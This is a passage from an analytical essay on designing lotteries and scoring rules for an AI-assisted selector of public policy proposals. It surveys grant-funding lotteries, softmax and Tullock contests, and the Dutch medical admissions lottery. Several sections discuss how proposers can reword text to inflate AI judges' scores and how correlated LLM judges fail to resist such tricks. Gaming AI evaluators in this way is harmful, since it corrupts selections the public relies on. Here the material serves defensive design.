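Organisers who keep the jump still have to decide who qualifies. A fixed pass mark gives proposers a known target, and they can stop once they reach it because a rival's better score doesn't push them out. This removes the race to outdo one another, but it doesn't limit how many proposals pass. If spending half a unit on rewording lifts any proposal over the mark, all 100 will pass. Each then has a 1% chance, worth one unit, and the screen's only effect is to make everyone spend half a unit on rewording.

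A fixed share avoids this because the pool stays at ten however well people game the scoring, and a place in it is always worth 10 units. But the cutoff rises with the scores, so proposers have to keep up with one another. A pass mark suits criteria that are hard to fake, such as traffic figures that the city checks, while a fixed share is safer for criteria that reward good writing. An organiser can use both by admitting the top ten of the proposals that pass the checks.

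How low to set the threshold depends partly on where scores stop being informative. If they barely predict quality below some point, ranking proposals there gives people a reason to game the scores but does little to improve selection. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence from about 130,000 grants awarded by the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers' scores identified the top 2%, but between there and the top 20% they carried almost no information about later success. Across the top fifth as a whole, the scores distinguished a more successful grant from a less successful one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

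Studies like this can follow only the projects that won funding. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, avoids this limit by studying 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference rejected, most of which have a record of later citations. Picking from the rejected papers by average score found more highly cited work than a random draw did, whatever number of extra places Wang assumed, so the scores were still informative below the acceptance line. The random draw covered all the rejected papers, including poor ones that a threshold would have excluded, which makes random selection look worse than it would in a threshold lottery.

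The two findings are about different fields, and citations are a weak guide to whether a policy such as a bus lane works. Still, the findings suggest that the right threshold for a selector depends on the scores, and that the organisers have to test how far down the range those scores remain informative.

### Letting uncertainty set the pool

The Swiss method makes the pool depend on how sure the reviewers are. This is useful because a funding decision can depend on who scores the application. Wang cites a 2011 analysis of Australian grant panels in which 59% of the funded applications would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them.

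*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure. A statistical model first corrects for assessors who are stricter or more generous than their colleagues. It then estimates the probability that one proposal is better than the other in each pair. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the sum of its rivals' probabilities of being better. If three rivals have probabilities of 10%, 50% and 80% of being better than a proposal, its expected rank is 2.4.

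Each expected rank comes with an interval that has a 50% probability of containing the true rank. The funder sorts the proposals from best to worst expected rank and puts a provisional funding line at the last one it can afford. It then funds the proposals whose whole interval is better than the line, rejects those whose whole interval is worse, and draws lots for the remaining places among those whose intervals include the line.

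Heyard and colleagues tried this on scores from a fellowship round in February 2020, in which five panels discussed 79 applications for 32 places. Three panels had a clear gap at the line and needed no draw. In each of the other two, four applicants would have drawn lots for two places, so chance would have decided four of the 32 fellowships. The foundation knew that lotteries were controversial, so it chose 50% intervals to keep the draws small. Wider intervals would have put more applicants in the pool. The foundation introduced the method in 2022, according to *Rethinking the research funding allocation process*, from the University of Zurich's Center for Reproducible Science.

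The size of the pool also depends heavily on how the funder builds the intervals. Using intervals from the foundation's model, Goldberg and colleagues found that 3.7% of proposals in a Swiss grant round would enter the draw. When they instead filled in each missing review with the lowest and then the highest possible score, the share rose to 26.9%. They also found that funding more proposals can lower a proposal's chances. In the same round, raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%, because the funding line moved to where more intervals overlapped it.

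The more serious problem for a policy selector is that these intervals measure disagreement between judges, which gaming may not cause. Baumann and colleagues found that one approach to rewording raised scores across different AI models. If the same rewording inflates every judge's score, the intervals stay narrow and the gamed proposal looks like a clear winner. Averaging many scores from one model makes this worse, because the average becomes very precise even though it may be wrong.

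Uncertainty is also a weaker reason for drawing lots than it seems. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder with a complete statistical model of how reviews relate to quality never needs a lottery, because picking the most promising proposals under that model always does at least as well on average. Their proof treats the reviews as given, so it doesn't weaken the case for using a lottery to discourage gaming. Organisers who draw lots for that reason should choose the pool based on how much gaming is worth, which the intervals don't measure.

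### Proposals that are clearly worse

MERIT assumes that the funder has no such statistical model, only a range of plausible quality for each proposal. If two ranges overlap, either proposal might be better. MERIT considers every ranking that fits the ranges and chooses the odds that would select the most of the best proposals, on average, if the ranking least favorable to those odds were correct. Unlike the Swiss method, it can give different odds to different proposals in the pool. In one test on conference papers, the odds ranged from 16% to 83%.

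It also allows a proposal to be chosen only if every clearly better proposal is chosen too. Proposal A is clearly better than proposal B, or "dominates" it, if the whole range for A is above the whole range for B. An ordinary threshold draw can easily break this rule, because it can pick the worse of two proposals that both pass the threshold and leave out the better one. Goldberg and colleagues argue that neither funders nor applicants would accept such a result.

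With one place to fill, a dominated proposal can never win under this rule. Suppose three plans have ranges of 6 to 8, 5 to 7, and 3 to 5. The first dominates the third, which drops out. The first two overlap, and MERIT gives each a 50% chance.

The dominance rule is an attractive safeguard, but it gives people inside the pool a reason to game again. If the first plan's proposer can raise its range by slightly more than a point, it no longer overlaps the second plan's range, so the second plan drops out. The first plan then goes from a half chance of adoption to certain adoption, a gain of 50 units. An equal draw among a fixed number of proposals offers no such reward. If all the ranges are very narrow, as they might be for an AI that scores consistently, the dominance rule turns the lottery back into the top-score rule.

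Organisers can keep most of the protection by applying the rule only to evidence that proposers can't inflate. If the city's own measurements show that one bus lane would be slower than another on every route and cost more to build, the slower one should not be in the draw. A rival's higher score from the selector is not enough to exclude a proposal.

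## Weighted lotteries, in which a higher score buys a higher chance

A weighted lottery gives higher-scoring proposals better odds without making any of them certain to win on a small lead. Everyone in the draw gains a little from an extra point, even proposers near the top, who would have no reason to raise their scores further in a threshold draw. However, organisers can limit how much each point improves the odds. How well this works depends on the formula that turns scores into chances. Economists and computer scientists have studied three such formulas closely.

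### The clipped linear lottery

To get rid of the jump at the lottery line, Goldberg and colleagues propose a rule in which the chance of selection rises in a straight line with the score. Scores run from 0 to 1. The organisers choose a slope w, and each proposal's chance is

> chance = w × score + b, cut off at 0 and 1

The amount b is the same for every proposal. The selector sets it so that the chances add up to k, the number of places.

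Their example has four candidates, two places and a slope of 2, for which b is −0.6. The lowest candidate's chance is 0 and the highest's is 1. The middle two get chances of 0.2 and 0.8, so their scores must be 0.4 and 0.7. To draw the winners, the organisers can lay the four chances end to end along a line two units long, pick a random point in the first unit, and take the candidates at that point and exactly one unit further on. The top candidate always wins, along with one of the middle two.

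The steepest safe schedule worked out earlier gave the top scorer a 13.6% chance and each lower score one percentage point less. It is a clipped linear lottery with a slope of 1. Adding places to such a lottery never lowers anyone's chance, though it can under the Swiss rule. Flattening the slope never shrinks the pool, so organisers who want a small pool can look for the flattest slope that keeps it within their limit.

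The smoothness theorem limits how much a change in score can change the chances of selection. Suppose one proposal's score rises by δ. If b stayed the same, its chance would rise by at most wδ. The chances would then add up to more than k, so b has to fall, lowering the chances of the proposals in the draw until the total is k again. No proposer can therefore gain more than wδ, and all the gains and losses together come to at most 2wδ. With a slope of 1 and adoption worth 100 units, a rise of 0.1 is worth at most 10 units to any proposer, whatever their rank. If every point takes the same effort to fake, organisers can meet the no-gaming condition by choosing a slope low enough that a point is never worth more than that effort.

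The price of this limit is regret, which is the expected value lost by randomising instead of following the top-score rule, with the scores taken at face value. With n proposals, Goldberg and colleagues prove that the regret is never more than

> k(1 − k/n) / (4w)

With 100 proposals, one place and a slope of 1, the winner scores on average at most about 0.25 below the leader, a quarter of the whole scale. This worst case occurs when one proposal is half a point ahead of 99 identical rivals. The leader wins 50.5% of the time, and otherwise the winner scores half a point lower. The average gap is smaller for most sets of proposals. Under the 13.6% schedule, it is only about 0.04.

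No other rule that is equally smooth can do much better in its own worst case. Suppose 100 proposals all score 0. Their chances add up to 1, so at least one proposal has a chance of 1% or less. If that proposal's score rises to δ, its chance can rise by at most wδ, so the selector still passes over the only good proposal with probability at least 0.99 − wδ. Its expected loss is therefore at least δ(0.99 − wδ). With a slope of w = 1, this bound is greatest when δ is about a half, where it is about 0.245. In general, the lower bound is 1 − k/n times the upper bound, provided the slope is at least about a half, so the two bounds are close when there are few places relative to the number of proposals.

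Goldberg and colleagues designed the rule for stability, so that one reviewer's stray point does not decide a grant. They do not model applicants who respond to the rule. The smoothness theorem still applies to gaming, because it holds whatever the reason a score changed. The regret bound is less informative, because it assumes the scores are right. If the top proposal's half-point lead came entirely from rewording, the public loses nothing when the lottery passes it over.

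### Softmax

The best-known alternative is softmax, which computer scientists also call the exponential mechanism. Each proposal's chance is

> chance = e^(score/τ) / the sum of e^(score/τ) over all proposals

The temperature τ controls how random the selection is. As τ falls towards zero, softmax approaches the top-score rule, and as τ grows, it approaches an equal draw. Raising one proposal's score by δ while the others stay the same multiplies its odds of winning by e^(δ/τ). To fill several places, the selector draws one winner, removes it and draws again. Goldberg and colleagues show that the regret is at most τ × log n for each place, where log is the natural logarithm.

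Suppose all 100 proposals score 0.5, and one proposer then finds a way to raise theirs to 0.6. The table shows, in units, how much that proposer gains and how much a front-runner who was already winning half the time would gain from the same 0.1 increase.

| | Gain for one of 100 equal proposals | Gain for a front-runner with an even chance | Upper bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-score rule | 99 | 50 (breaking a tie) | 0 |
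| Clipped linear, slope 1 | 9.9 | at most 10 | 0.25 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.05 | 5.9 | 38 | 0.23 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 1.7 | 23 | 0.46 |

Among many proposals with equal scores, softmax at a temperature of 0.05 looks better than the clipped linear rule, because it leaves less to gain from a higher score for about the same guarantee on regret. In the front-runner's column, the clipped linear rule looks better. Softmax multiplies odds, and at this temperature a rise of 0.1 in score multiplies them by 7.4, which raises a 1% chance to 7% and an even chance to 88%. The front-runner therefore has the most to gain, and may well be the best informed and best funded proposer.

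Organisers could raise the temperature until even the front-runner gains little from a higher score. For a single place, softmax is steepest when a proposal has an even chance of winning. Its slope there is 1/(4τ), so a temperature of 0.25 matches the clipped linear rule's slope of 1. At that temperature, one proposal scoring 0.9 against 99 that score 0 wins only 27% of the time, compared with 90% under the clipped linear rule, because softmax gives every proposal some chance and the 99 small chances add up. This is a serious defect for public policy, since one would hope that harmful plans score lowest, and softmax could still select them.

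Goldberg and colleagues compared the clipped linear rule with softmax on the real reviews they had used to test the older lotteries. The clipped linear rule had lower regret at every level of smoothness they tried.

### Proposers who can't foresee their rank

So far the comparison assumes that proposers can foresee their rank. If they can't, only the average gain matters to them, and the smooth rules lose much of their appeal. The table uses the earlier bell curve of scores and the half-unit rewording, whose quarter-point gain is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each lottery is set so that a proposer who can't foresee their rank would just break even by rewording if nobody else did.

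| | Average score of the chosen proposal, in standard deviations above the field's mean | Most that a well-informed proposer could gain by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Top-score rule | 2.5 | 100 units |
| Equal draw among the top 55 | 0.7 | 1.8 units |
| Clipped linear, slope 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 units |
| Softmax, τ = 0.12 | 0.5 | about 1.5 units |

The plain threshold draw picks slightly better proposals than either weighted lottery. This fits a general result in *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) that the best rule for a broad class of organisers' aims is a step function with at most two jumps. But a consultancy that knows it is just below the line can still game the threshold draw, since rewording earns it 1.8 units and costs half a unit. The clipped linear rule gives nobody that opportunity, so the case for a smooth rule is stronger when proposers can predict their scores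 better.

To the extent the scores can be trusted, each of the three lotteries here gives up well over half of the top-score rule's advantage over an equal draw. The loss is this large because the lotteries are meant to deter gaming that costs only half a unit when the prize is worth 100.

### What differential privacy adds

The theory of lying under softmax grew out of work on protecting people's data. A procedure is differentially private at level ε if changing one person's data multiplies the chance of any outcome by at most e^ε. McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, pointed out that a person who can barely affect the outcome also has little reason to lie, whatever they want. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, gave a limit on the gain from lying, which is 2ε if the best outcome is worth 1 to the person and ε is at most 1. The gains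 of groups are limited too, though a group of ten can gain about ten times as much.

These guarantees work best when many people each have little influence. Suppose 10,000 residents rate 100 proposals from 0 to 1, and the selector applies softmax to the average ratings at a temperature of 0.002. One resident can move an average by at most 0.0001, so lying can change any proposal's chance by at most a factor of about 1.11, and hardly anyone has a reason to misreport. The regret is below 0.01, so the city gets nearly the best-rated policy.

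A proposer who writes for the selector controls much more than one rating in 10,000. Rewording their proposal can raise its score by 0.05, which at the same temperature multiplies its odds by e^25, or about 70 billion. Limiting this gain to the factor of 1.11 requires raising the temperature to 0.5. A perfect proposal is then only about seven times as likely to be chosen as the worst one, and the regret bound guarantees nothing because it is larger than the whole scale.

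Proposers also care about one outcome far more than the rest. Multiplying the odds by 1.11 is worth only a tenth of a unit when a proposal has a 1% chance, but 2.5 units, or five times the cost of rewording, when it has even odds. Theorists call a rule "approximately truthful" when nobody can gain much by lying. That may be good enough when lying takes effort or troubles the conscience, but when software can reword a proposal with almost no effort, even a small gain is a reason to do it.

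Differential privacy limits how much any change in a score can affect the odds, but it still allows jumps because it doesn't require small changes to have small effects. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of a rule that looks at a single review and shifts the odds when its score passes one half. The rule is differentially private, yet a tiny change that takes the score past one half shifts the odds by a fixed amount.

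Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, identified a deeper problem. If no report makes much difference, every report, true or false, is nearly the best one. They also found cases where lying was better. Their remedy is to run softmax most of the time and, with a small probability, a different procedure that punishes lies.

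They illustrate it with a government that can afford two of three retraining programmes. Everyone ranks the programmes, the government uses the rankings to pick two, and each person goes to whichever of the two they ranked higher. Someone might falsely rank their second choice last to help their favourite get picked. So the government occasionally picks the two programmes at random, but still assigns people by their reported rankings. If the random pair leaves out their favourite, the person who lied goes to the programme they like least.

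Truth-telling becomes strictly best when

> q × p × γ ≥ 2ε

Here q is how often the punishing procedure runs, p is the chance that it picks an outcome that exposes the lie, and γ is what the liar then loses. In the retraining example, p is a third. If the three programmes are worth 1, 2 and 3, γ is a third of the best outcome's value, so q has to be at least 18 times ε. With an ε of 0.01, the government would ignore everyone's preferences at least 18% of the time. In a large population, the government can use a much smaller ε, and therefore a much smaller q. The total loss then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the population, but only if each person can change the government's objective by at most a fixed amount divided by the population size.

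Gaming a policy proposal seems to carry no similar punishment. Someone who misranks the programmes ends up in one they don't want, but a proposer who pads a bus-lane plan with assurances about fairness wants it adopted whether or not the assurances are true. The closest equivalent would be a contract that holds winners to what they wrote, which can only cover promises that someone can check.

If participants can pay, softmax can be made fully truthful by attaching a price to each report, as *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (Huang and Kannan, 2012) shows. Each participant pays for the harm their report does to the others, measured by the others' expected benefit plus a term for how random the draw is. This suits an auction of oil fields, but charging people for influence over a city's bus lanes would create other problems. The method also needs people to state what each outcome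 is worth to them, whereas a policy selector reads their prose.

### Chances in proportion to effort

Clipped linear and softmax rules start from scores and do not say how hard people will work to raise them. The standard model of that is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. If contestant i spends xᵢ, their chance of winning is

> xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r)

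The exponent r sets how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. At r = 0 everyone has an equal chance, at r = 1 chances are proportional to effort, and as r grows the contestant who puts in the most effort becomes almost certain to win. Softmax produces a Tullock contest if every doubling of effort adds the same amount to a score, and a higher temperature then means a lower r.

The waste among equal rivals follows in a few steps. Suppose the prize is worth V to each of n contestants, and everyone else spends y. A contestant who spends x expects

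> V × x^r / (x^r + (n − 1)y^r) − x

They keep spending until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit of expected prize. Differentiating with respect to x gives the condition

> V × r × x^(r−1) × (n − 1)y^r / (x^r + (n − 1)y^r)² = 1

Equal rivals all end up at the same amount, so y equals x. The condition then simplifies to x = r(n − 1)V/n², and multiplying by n gives the total:

> total spending = r(n − 1)V/n

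The total waste is proportional to r. With 100 proposers and a prize of 100 units, it is 99 units at r = 1, 49.5 at r = 0.5 and 9.9 at r = 0.1.

Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives this result for r up to 1. The formula holds slightly beyond that, until r reaches n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals but only about 1.01 for 100. Above that limit, the formula would have everyone putting in more effort than their chance of winning is worth, so they would do better to stay out. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that when r is above 2 for everyone, no stable outcome exists in which each contestant settles on a definite amount of effort. A selector close to the top-score rule is in that range, so the formula is a guide to how much effort a fairly flat lottery saves, but not to how much people waste without one.

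It also takes the number of contestants as fixed. Corchón works out what happens when people can choose between entering the contest and doing something productive. Suppose the prize is worth 100 units and the productive alternative is worth one. At r = 1, ten people enter and spend 90 units between them. At r = 0.5, about 51 enter and spend 49. At r = 0.1, about 90 enter and spend 10. Each entrant also gives up the one unit they could have produced elsewhere, so the total cost is 100 units in every case, the whole value of the prize. A flatter contest reduces the polishing but attracts so many more people that the saving disappears. This is less of a loss in public policy, where a new entrant may bring a good idea, but organisers who flatten the odds should expect more proposals.

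### When more chance means more effort

*Success functions in large contests* (2024) draws on earlier work to show that in a large contest between identical people, a noisier (in a precise sense) measure of performance lowers effort, however many prizes there are.

Extra chance can instead make unequal rivals try harder. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) notes that the Tullock contest is the usual illustration of why a gap in ability discourages both sides. The weaker side sees little point in trying, so the stronger side can win without trying hard. Extra chance gives the weaker side some hope of winning, so the stronger side has to work to stay ahead.

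Corchón's analysis of unequal contests makes it possible to calculate the effect. In a two-person Tullock contest, each rival spends in proportion to what winning is worth to them. If p₁ and p₂ are their chances of winning and V₁ and V₂ are their prizes, then

> total spending = r × p₁ × p₂ × (V₁ + V₂)

Lowering r reduces the first factor, but it also raises p₁ × p₂ by bringing the two chances closer together, and either effect can be larger.

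Suppose a consultancy's client would gain 100 units from a policy, and a residents' group would gain 10 from a rival one. At r = 1, the consultancy wins 91% of the time and the two sides spend 9.1 units in total. At r = 0.5, its chance falls to 76% and total spending rises to 10.0. Total spending peaks at 10.7 when r is about two-thirds, and falls to 6.3 at r = 0.25. If the residents' group would gain only 1 unit, the increase is much larger, from 1.0 at r = 1 to 4.9 at r = 0.33. Lowering r slightly from 1, which makes the outcome more random, raises total spending whenever one side values winning more than about 4.7 times as much as the other.

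If the effort is gaming, adding a little chance can make things worse in a contest with one dominant proposer, though it still helps the residents, who win 24% of the time instead of 9%. The problem is less likely with 100 proposals, because the leader will usually have some close rivals, and extra chance reduces spending among close rivals. It is more of a concern in a narrow call with two or three serious bidders, such as a contract that only one large firm is well placed to win.

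Valvassori Bolgè finds another way that chance can raise effort, this time among identical contestants. When scores measure effort accurately or nearly so, a random draw among everyone above a threshold produces the most total effort, because it attracts people who would stay out of a contest that only the very best could win. When scores are noisier, picking the best performers produces more effort. Valvassori Bolgè treats this as good news for an organiser who wants effort, but an organiser who expects the effort to go into gaming should want less of it.

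### The Dutch medical school lottery

From 1975 to 1998, the Netherlands chose its medical students by a weighted lottery that gave applicants with better grades better odds. *Lotteries for Education* (Boyle, 2010) traces the scheme to a political compromise. Left-wing parties and student representatives held that everyone who had passed the right school exams was entitled to study medicine, so an unweighted lottery was the only fair way to ration places. Conservative parties, employers and the medical profession wanted places to go to the applicants with the best grades. Neither side had a majority in parliament. Vermaat, an economist and Christian Democratic member, proposed the weighted formula as a compromise.

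In the mid-1990s about 5,000 people a year competed for 1,800 places in medicine. Each applicant received a random number and won a place if it was low enough. The cutoff depended on the applicant's average grade in the school-leaving exams, which Dutch schools mark out of 10. Boyle inferred the chances below from published data, so they are typical rather than official values.

| Average grade | Share of applicants | Chance of a place |
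|---|---|---|
| 8.5 or more | 2% | 80% |
| 8.0 to 8.5 | 5% | 60% |
| 7.5 to 8.0 | 9% | 50% |
| 7.0 to 7.5 | 21% | 40% |
| 6.5 to 7.0 | 22% | 33% |
| Below 6.5 | 30% | 25% |

Applicants without a standard Dutch grade made up the rest, with a chance of about 40%.

The chance of admission rises in steps rather than smoothly, but the steps are small. The largest, at a grade of 8.5, adds 20 percentage points. If the universities had admitted students by grade alone, the cutoff would have been near 7.0, and a hundredth of a grade there could have decided whether someone became a doctor. The Dutch could also safely let the odds rise more steeply with the score than a policy selector can, because a grade average from national exams and moderated school tests is much harder to fake than a well-worded paragraph.

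The lottery seems to have reduced quality only slightly. A commission led by the psychologist Piet Drenth reported on the scheme in 1997. Its figures for medicine, dentistry and veterinary science cover 3,686 applicants, of whom 1,375 got in and 1,139 could expect to graduate. Boyle calculates that picking strictly by grade would have produced about 67 more graduates, an increase of roughly 6%. Grades predicted success in the first year, but they predicted success in the final exams much less well. More than 70% of students in the lowest band eventually qualified.

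Applicants could reapply every year without limit, which further evened out their chances. After three attempts, someone in the lowest band had a 58% chance of having won a place, compared with 99% for someone in the top band. In 1995, more than 600 of about 4,000 applicants had already tried at least twice.

In 1996 Meike Vernooij, who had an average of 9.6, became the subject of a national controversy after losing the draw. She lost three times, which would happen to fewer than one in 100 applicants with her grades. The Drenth commission, which the minister of education set up in response, judged the system broadly sound but thought it socially unacceptable to turn away the very best applicants. It proposed reserving half the places for the top scorers and filling most of the others by an unweighted draw. The government instead guaranteed a place to everyone with a grade of 7.5 or more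 and kept a weighted lottery, with slightly different weights, for the rest.

The reform protected students like Vernooij, but it also created a much larger jump in an applicant's chance at the cutoff. Under the old rules, moving from just below 7.5 to just above it raised the chance from about 40% to 50%. Under the new rules, it raised the chance from roughly 40% to 100%, which is three times the largest step under the old rules. Any selector that uses a weighted lottery will face the same pressure to guarantee places for the best the first time an outstanding proposal loses, and such a guarantee gives applicants a strong reason to game the cutoff again.

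Drenth's commission rejected an unweighted lottery among all qualified applicants because it would weaken the incentive to earn good grades. Valvassori Bolgè reports that the University of Amsterdam has since adopted one to admit medical students for 2026/27, and that its vice-dean of education defends it as a way to promote equal opportunities and diversity.

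## Drawing the criteria or the judges at random

Organisers can also keep the rule that the highest score wins but choose the criteria or judges at random. They publish a list of possible criteria or judges and, after submissions close, draw the ones that will count. The winner is then always the best proposal by a standard the organisers chose, which is easier to defend to the losers than a lottery that passed over the top-scoring proposal. But this discourages gaming only if proposers can't prepare for every possible draw.

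Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. In 2004 Bevan and Hood made the same argument about English hospitals, which had learned to game their published performance targets. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite both and analyze when the idea works.

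### Hedging between two tasks

In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. Effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome for the worker as effort on the easier one. If both tasks pay the same known rate, the worker does only the easier one. If the employer offers a choice of two pay schemes, each with a bonus for a different task, workers won't choose the bonus for the task they find harder, because a bonus is worth most to someone who finds that task easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of known, linear pay rates gets both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks.

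Now suppose the employer announces that a coin toss will decide which task pays a rate of β and which pays only kβ, where k is less than 1, and that the worker won't learn the result until the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk will hedge by doing some of each. As long as they do, the difference in effort between the two tasks is

> ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

where r measures the worker's dislike of risk. Take a harder task that costs 20% more and a coin toss that picks one task to pay a rate of 1 while the other pays nothing. A worker with an r of 4 puts 55% of their effort into the easier task. At an r of 1 the share is 71%, and below about 0.4 the worker gambles on the easier task alone.

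Workers want to be compensated when their pay depends on a coin flip. For any random scheme, some non-random scheme gets as much total effort with less risk, so the employer gains from randomizing only if a better balance of effort between tasks is worth the extra cost. Ederer and colleagues prove that the random scheme is always worse for the employer if the employer knows which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to hedge, or if the employer's need for balance is weaker than the worker's preference for the easier task.

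The random scheme does better if the employer values balance enough and the worker only slightly prefers one task. It also does better if the worker is very risk-averse and the employer measures performance very accurately, or if the measurement errors on the two tasks are tiny or nearly identical. These comparisons cover only simple linear pay, which Ederer and colleagues chose because more complicated contracts are hard to design and understand.

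### When only one proposal can win

The proposer with a week to spend on a bus-lane plan must similarly choose between working on, say, the traffic figures and the section on fairness. But a worker hedges to get middling pay instead of risking very low pay, while a proposer's plan is either adopted or not. Splitting the week therefore helps the proposer only if it raises the chance of adoption. Ederer and colleagues note that hedging also disappears in an earlier model, where effort changes only the probability of success.

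Under the top-score rule, dividing effort between criteria can lower a proposer's chance of winning. Suppose the selector in the running example draws one of two criteria and adopts the proposal that scores highest on it. Scores on each criterion follow a bell curve, and a proposer with 99 rivals has time to gain either one standard deviation on one criterion or half of one on both. Splitting the time gives a 3.2% chance of winning. Putting it all into one criterion gives 8.2% if the selector draws that criterion and 1% if it doesn't, for an average of 4.6%. Focusing on one criterion works better here because beating 99 rivals takes an exceptional score.

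If the selector instead averaged the two criteria, and scores on them were unrelated, the same effort would give about a 4.8% chance however the proposer divided it. Drawing the criterion at random barely lowers the value of gaming here, and it gives proposers a new reason to write lopsided plans.

Combining the random criterion with a wide threshold lottery reverses the incentive, but only slightly. If the 50 best proposals on the drawn criterion enter a draw with equal odds, splitting the time gives a 1.38% chance of winning and concentrating it gives 1.34%. Organisers who mainly want balanced proposals could get them more directly by setting a pass mark on every criterion.

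Neither arrangement does much about a proposer who can fake every criterion. In the employer's case, effort on either task is real work, and the employee games the scheme by neglecting the other task. A proposer who adds unsupported assurances under every published heading is protected whatever the draw, but those assurances do not benefit the public.

### Mixing scoring rules

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, ask when a random mix of accept-or-reject rules makes fewer mistakes than the best single rule. People know the rules and the odds of each, and decide how to present themselves before a rule is drawn. The best mix can't be worse than the best single rule, because always using that rule counts as a mix.

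Their theorem shows that the best mix is strictly better than the best single rule when two conditions hold. The best single rule must still make mistakes once people respond to it, and there must be two equally good rules that no single response can game at once. A city might be able to judge a bus lane equally well from traffic counts or from bus operators' timing data. If faking one does not improve the other, a proposer must either fake both, which is harder, or fake one and hope the draw picks it. Geary and Gouk think such cases are realistic, because data often contain several signs of the same underlying quality.

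The proof uses a 50–50 mix of the two rules. Any response games at most one of them. The gamed rule makes as many mistakes as it would alone and the other makes fewer, so the mix makes fewer mistakes on average than either rule used alone.

The weak step is the assumption that a rule makes fewer mistakes when people fail to game it. This is true of unqualified people, but qualified people sometimes have to raise their scores to pass too. Suppose the bar is 52 on each of two tests, and each extra point uses up a third of what acceptance is worth. A qualified person with 50 on both would give up two-thirds of that value to pass a test they knew would be used. If the test is picked at random, the same effort gives them only a half chance of acceptance, so they stay at 50 and lose a place they would have won under either test alone. Picking the rule at random is safer when most of the people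 who would game it are unqualified.

### Whether AI judges differ enough

If the rules in the mix are different language models, the second condition requires wording that raises one model's score to leave another's unchanged. Baumann and colleagues found that one approach to rewording raised scores across different models. If a text raises every model's score by the same amount, drawing the model at random does not make gaming any less worthwhile.

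Studies of AI judges' ordinary mistakes also suggest that the judges are too alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

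A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

> effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.56 are worth 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The best single model did about as well as their majority vote on that test, and better on two related tests. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

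Choosing a pool of models whose errors differ is difficult. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that mixing model families doesn't make errors independent if all the judges get the same prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that even specialised scoring systems made many of the same mistakes as general language models.

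Hossain and colleagues did find one combination, leading models with small open-weight ones, whose errors were nearly unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). But the small models were much less accurate, so a judge drawn at random from the mixed pool of 11 would be right 78% of the time, compared with 92% for one drawn from the three leading models above.

Drawing the judge at random helps against judges' favouritism towards their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), by Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, four families of open-weight model each favoured text from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A proposer who knows which family will judge can write with a model from that family. If the organisers draw one of four families at random, the proposer guesses right only a quarter of the time. Averaging several judges is another remedy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices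 Matter?* (2026) finds that adding a second judge reduces bias the most and that judges beyond the third add little.

The evidence on shared errors is indirect, because nobody had written the test texts to fool the judges. Two models could make the same ordinary mistakes and still respond to different tricks. Before relying on a random judge, organisers can test whether the same tricks work on several models by rewording some old proposals until one model's scores rise, then scoring the reworded versions with the others. If most of the increase carries over, drawing the judge at random will do little to discourage gaming.

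### Random criteria and secret criteria

Organisers fix secret criteria in advance and hope that nobody works them out, so a leak ruins them. Random criteria avoid this risk because there is nothing to leak until the draw.

Secrecy can also cause mistakes. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) takes a rule designed to withstand gaming and compares its error rate when applicants know the rule with its error rate when they estimate it from a sample of earlier decisions. The "price of opacity" is the second error rate minus the first.

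They prove that secrecy increases the error rate whenever it changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the published rule's error rate. Secrecy can correct no more mistakes than the published rule would have made, so if it changes more than twice that many outcomes, it must cause more mistakes than it corrects. Secrecy can reduce errors when applicants' wrong guesses happen to cancel the rule's own mistakes.

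In a test on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few earlier decisions, and by about 4 points even when each had seen 4,096. The rule set a stricter threshold on the assumption that creditworthy people would change their applications to meet it, but people who misjudged the rule changed the wrong things or changed too little. When applicants had few examples to learn from, about half of the creditworthy ones whom the lender would have approved under a published rule were rejected.

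Applicants who knew fewer borrowers had less to learn from, so they did worse. A policy selector with secret criteria would favour the consultancy in the same way, because the consultancy sees the results of ten clients while a residents' group sees only its own.

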